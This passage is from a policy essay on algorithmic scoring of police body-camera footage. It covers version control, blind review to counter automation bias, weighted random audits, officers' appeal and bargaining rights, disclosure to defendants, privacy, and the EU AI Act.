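These tests accomplish little unless the department decides beforehand what it will do about a bad result. For example, it could agree to stop publishing racial comparisons if the model's average error differs between groups by more than 0.1 points. Without such a rule, officials could dismiss a result they don't like by blaming the sample size.

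### Keeping the model fixed

The contract should require the vendor to notify the department before changing the model, the prompt or the speech recogniser. The department can then rescore a fixed set of old stops and compare the results. It should also store the version number and transcript with each score, so that an officer who appeals months later can have the same system run again.

A department that stays on a fixed version of the model doesn't get later improvements, and the vendor may charge to keep that version available. If the product depends on another company's model, the vendor may not be able to promise this. A department that can't keep the old version should at least avoid comparing scores from before and after the model changes.

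### Reviewing the footage before seeing the score

Automation bias is the tendency to defer to a computer. R Street Institute's *How Sheriffs Can Get Body Camera AI Right* (2026) gives the example of a Tennessee woman who spent five months in jail for frauds in North Dakota, a state she had never visited, because of a wrong facial match. People were involved in that case, so requiring "human oversight" isn't enough.

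A better procedure would work like this:

1. The software puts low-scoring stops in a queue together with randomly chosen ones.
2. A reviewer from outside the officer's chain of command watches the whole stop, without knowing why it is in the queue.
3. The reviewer records what happened and whether it broke a specific rule.
4. Only then does the reviewer see the score and rationale, and any later change to the finding stays on the record.

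The review queue needs to include random stops as well as flagged ones. Otherwise, the reviewer would know that the software had flagged every stop, even with the scores hidden.

The main drawback is the time that review takes. The sampled Los Angeles stops averaged 15 minutes, so watching 20 stops of that length takes five hours. The R Street Institute describes a trial of software that drafts police reports, in which officers spent the time they saved checking the drafts. Careful reviewers could likewise spend the time that scoring saves on checking the scores, though they would at least be watching more useful footage.

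Reviewers can also err by approving everything. A department can check for this by including stops that experts have already judged and seeing whether reviewers catch the violations. New York's experience suggests that feedback helps. Its central auditors once found far fewer violations than the monitor's team, but their results became much closer after the two groups worked together. In the first half of 2025, the auditors judged 8% of stops unlawful, compared with the team's 11%. The supervisors improved little, perhaps because they were judging officers they work with every day.

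For a serious accusation, one reviewer may not be enough. In the earlier New York study, two retired judges reviewed each encounter, and a third had to settle disagreements in about 8% of low-level encounters. If judges disagree that often about whether someone was free to leave, a single sergeant's opinion about respect is a weak basis for punishment.

### Looking at what the software didn't flag

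A department that reviews only flagged stops never learns what the software misses. Random review of the rest is the remedy, but the results need weighting. Here is an invented example for a department with 10,000 stops, in which reviewers watch 100 flagged stops and 100 unflagged ones:

| | All stops | Reviewed | Violations found | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,000 | 100 | 30 | 300 |
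| Unflagged | 9,000 | 100 | 2 | 180 |

Reviewers found violations in 32 of the 200 stops they watched, or 16%. That is higher than the estimated rate for all stops because flagged stops make up half of the reviewed sample but only a tenth of all stops. Weighting for this difference gives an estimated 480 violations in 10,000 stops, or 4.8%, including 180 that the software missed.

The figure of 180 is very uncertain because it comes from only two stops. The true number could plausibly range from about 20 to 630. Reviewing 500 unflagged stops instead of 100 would narrow that range a lot, but would take about 125 hours of viewing.

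New York now uses this kind of weighting to estimate unreported stops. The NYPD Monitor's 2025 audits took a fixed number of videos from each category, and 26% of the stops in those videos lacked a report. After weighting, the monitor estimated that 18% of stops lacked a report, or more than 5,500 in the year.

The Stanford-affiliated team projected 5,490 recordings of undocumented stops a month. At about two recordings per encounter, that would be roughly 2,700 stops, about six times the monitor's estimate of 460. The corrected figure of about 1,100 recordings implies around 550 stops, which is much closer. The monitor's estimate and the corrected figure both rest on small numbers of audited stops, but they suggest that the larger projection was far too high.

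Random review also has to cover every unit, because a gap in the audits can hide the officers who most need checking. Queens Daily Eagle's *NYPD units continued unconstitutional stops in 2025, federal monitor finds* reports that New York's police didn't audit one citywide specialised team from March 2023 until March 2026. By the end of 2025, 83% of stops by such teams were lawful, compared with 94% for regular patrol officers.

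### Notice and the right to contest

An officer can't contest a score without knowing it exists. Before scoring begins, a department should tell officers and their union what the software measures, who sees the results and what consequences may follow. The R Street Institute recommends involving both groups in writing the policy. Seattle gave its officers no such notice, and their reaction ended the software contract.

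An officer who appeals needs the recording, transcript, score, model version and a full list of the reasons given. The officer should be able to correct the transcript and have the stop rescored. Someone who wasn't involved in the first review should then watch the recording and decide whether the finding stands, even if the new score is just as low.

Reviewing appeals takes staff time, and a department that scores every stop could face a lot of them. It can reduce the number by allowing formal appeals only when a score leads to some consequence. But then it must count every real consequence, including when a supervisor passes over an officer for a desirable assignment because of low scores.

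American law gives officers some of these rights, depending on what is at stake. In Cleveland Board of Education v. Loudermill (1985), the Supreme Court held that public employees who can be fired only for cause must get notice of the charges, an explanation of the evidence and a chance to respond before they are fired. The ruling probably doesn't cover an officer whose low score leads only to a conversation with a sergeant.

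State law may require additional safeguards. In California, an officer must have a chance to read an adverse comment before it goes into the officer's personnel file, and then has 30 days to respond in writing. A low score would probably count as an adverse comment.

The closest case on secret scoring involved Houston's schools, which used a private company's algorithm to rate teachers by their students' test results. The company treated its method as a trade secret. In 2017, a federal court let the teachers' due process claim go to trial because they had no meaningful way to check that their scores were correct. The district then settled and agreed not to fire teachers over scores they couldn't verify.

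One trial court's ruling doesn't bind other courts, and there doesn't seem to be a comparable decision about police scoring. But the court's reasoning fits an officer whose department relies on a vendor that won't explain its scores, as Polis declined to do for TrustStat. Even an open model like the one in Los Angeles may not fully satisfy that reasoning, because an officer could rerun the model and get the same score without learning whether it was right.

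### Bargaining with police unions

Bargaining rights also vary by state, because the federal law on private-sector unions doesn't cover city and county employees. In many states, a police department must negotiate with the union over discipline and other working conditions. North Carolina bars collective bargaining by public employees.

The purpose of the scoring may determine whether the department has to bargain with the officers' union. In 2006, the California Supreme Court ruled that the city of Claremont didn't have to negotiate before making officers fill in a form for a study of racial profiling. An anonymous study of average respect is fairly similar. A system that affects discipline is much more likely to require bargaining, and a union could reasonably ask for limits on how the scores are used, a testing period and access to the evidence.

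Bargaining can delay a useful tool or weaken it. A union might agree to scoring only if supervisors never learn which officer made the stop, which would rule out coaching. But Seattle's experience suggests that skipping negotiation can take longer in the end.

### Defendants and the public

A score could also matter to someone the officer arrested. Under Brady v. Maryland (1963), prosecutors must disclose evidence that favours the defendant if it could affect the outcome. Giglio v. United States (1972) applies this to evidence that undermines a witness's credibility, and Kyles v. Whitley (1995) extends it to evidence that only the police have.

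A low respect score alone probably wouldn't meet that test, since rudeness is weak evidence of dishonesty. A reviewer's finding that the officer's report contradicts the recording is much more likely to meet it. The hardest case is a flag that nobody has reviewed. If software marks an encounter as a probable undocumented stop and the officer later testifies that the person was free to leave, a defence lawyer would want to know about the flag. The prosecution could answer that it is only a statistical guess. Courts don't seem to have settled this, so a department should assume that a judge may one day order it to hand over its flags.

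The R Street Institute recommends giving prosecutors and defence lawyers equal access to the footage, ideally within a day or two of an arrest. That would make the score less important, because the defence could watch the encounter itself.

Public access to scores depends on state records law. New York repealed its special secrecy rule for police personnel records in 2020, though agencies can still withhold some material to protect privacy. California keeps most such records confidential, with exceptions that include confirmed findings of dishonesty or unlawful searches. A citywide average should therefore be much easier to obtain than one officer's scores, and a confirmed finding may become public even if the raw scores stay confidential.

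Publishing a citywide average is also fairer to officers than publishing a ranking, because those ranked lowest may just have been unlucky, and a later correction would do little to repair their reputations.

### Who controls the footage

Farhang Heydari and five co-authors evaluated Truleo from a civil-liberties perspective in the Cardozo Law Review in July 2025. *Putting Police Body-Worn Camera Footage to Work* examines how the platform works, the policy choices the company made, and its safeguards and risks. It recommends three things to policymakers considering such software:

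- independent testing of the claimed benefits;
- democratic authorisation before the police deploy it;
- continuing transparency and public input about how it works and how the police use it.

Public input matters because supervisors choose what Truleo flags. The options include interrupting people, swearing, using force and muting the camera, according to ProPublica. A department could flag swearing but not muted cameras without the public knowing. If the city council had to approve the list, its members could question such omissions.

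Heydari and colleagues find that the law leaves many important decisions about body cameras to the police. They worry that cameras meant to hold officers accountable are increasingly used to investigate everyone else. Software that rates officers' respect can serve both purposes, because a transcript that shows how an officer spoke also contains everything the driver said.

*Putting Police Body-Worn Camera Footage to Work* argues that tools like Truleo won't reach their full potential while the police alone control the data. Its most ambitious proposal is to treat footage as "civic data" that belongs to the public, so that researchers and oversight bodies can use it too. Police control of the data is a problem in Los Angeles, where the researchers' contract with the police prevents them from releasing videos, audio or unredacted transcripts, so outsiders can't check the ratings against the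 stops.

The R Street Institute also recommends independent oversight, such as by a civilian review board or an inspector general, and testing of the software by outside auditors. The auditors need access to more than the vendor's summary figures, because they can't tell from those alone whether the scores are right.

### Privacy for the people recorded

Wider access makes privacy harder to protect. Drivers don't choose to appear in the recordings, which may include their addresses, medical problems and children. Much of this stays obscure in practice when nobody watches the footage, but transcribing all the footage makes it searchable by name or phrase.

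Removing private details is expensive. In Spokane, Washington, police staff spend about 11 minutes redacting each minute of footage, which costs $8.36, according to a city study cited by the R Street Institute. Redacting a 15-minute stop would take nearly three hours and cost about $125. Automatic redaction could be much cheaper, but one missed name can identify someone.

Bringing approved researchers to the data is safer than sending the data to them. Los Angeles did this by having annotators work at police headquarters. The department can also run the model on its own computers, delete transcripts on a schedule and forbid anyone to search them for suspects. Scores about drivers, such as Truleo's measure of noncompliance, need particular care because drivers have no practical way to see or dispute them.

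Some states have begun to set rules. Illinois recently added retention limits and a ban on live biometric analysis to its body-camera law, according to R Street Institute's 2025 study, *AI-powered police body cameras are renewing privacy and bias concerns*. The study also proposes pausing recording or AI analysis during sensitive moments such as medical exams.

Deleting data can conflict with other safeguards, because an officer contesting a score needs the transcript and a defendant might too. A sensible compromise is to delete transcripts of routine stops quickly and keep those connected to a complaint, an appeal or a criminal case.

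### Europe's stricter rules

The European Union's AI Act treats software that monitors and evaluates workers' performance or behaviour as high-risk. A system that scores police officers for their employer would normally fall into that category. The Act requires such systems to meet standards for accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight. Employers must also tell workers and their representatives before using one.

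These rules were due to apply in August 2026, but an amendment that came into force in July 2026 postponed them to December 2, 2027. Once they apply, an officer subject to a significant decision based on such a system can ask for an explanation of the system's role. The EU's data protection law already restricts fully automated decisions with serious effects.

A separate rule, in force since February 2, 2025, bans AI that infers workers' emotions from biometric data, such as their faces or voices, except for medical or safety reasons. A European department would probably break this rule if it used facial expressions and tone of voice to judge whether an officer was calm, as TrustStat appears to do.

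Europe's ban on inferring workers' emotions from biometric data doesn't cover a model that reads only a transcript, because written words aren't biometric. It also doesn't cover drivers, because they don't work for the police, but software that infers a driver's anger from their voice would count as high-risk. European law therefore creates an incentive to score officers from text alone, which avoids some intrusive monitoring but misses contempt that an officer may show through tone of voice.
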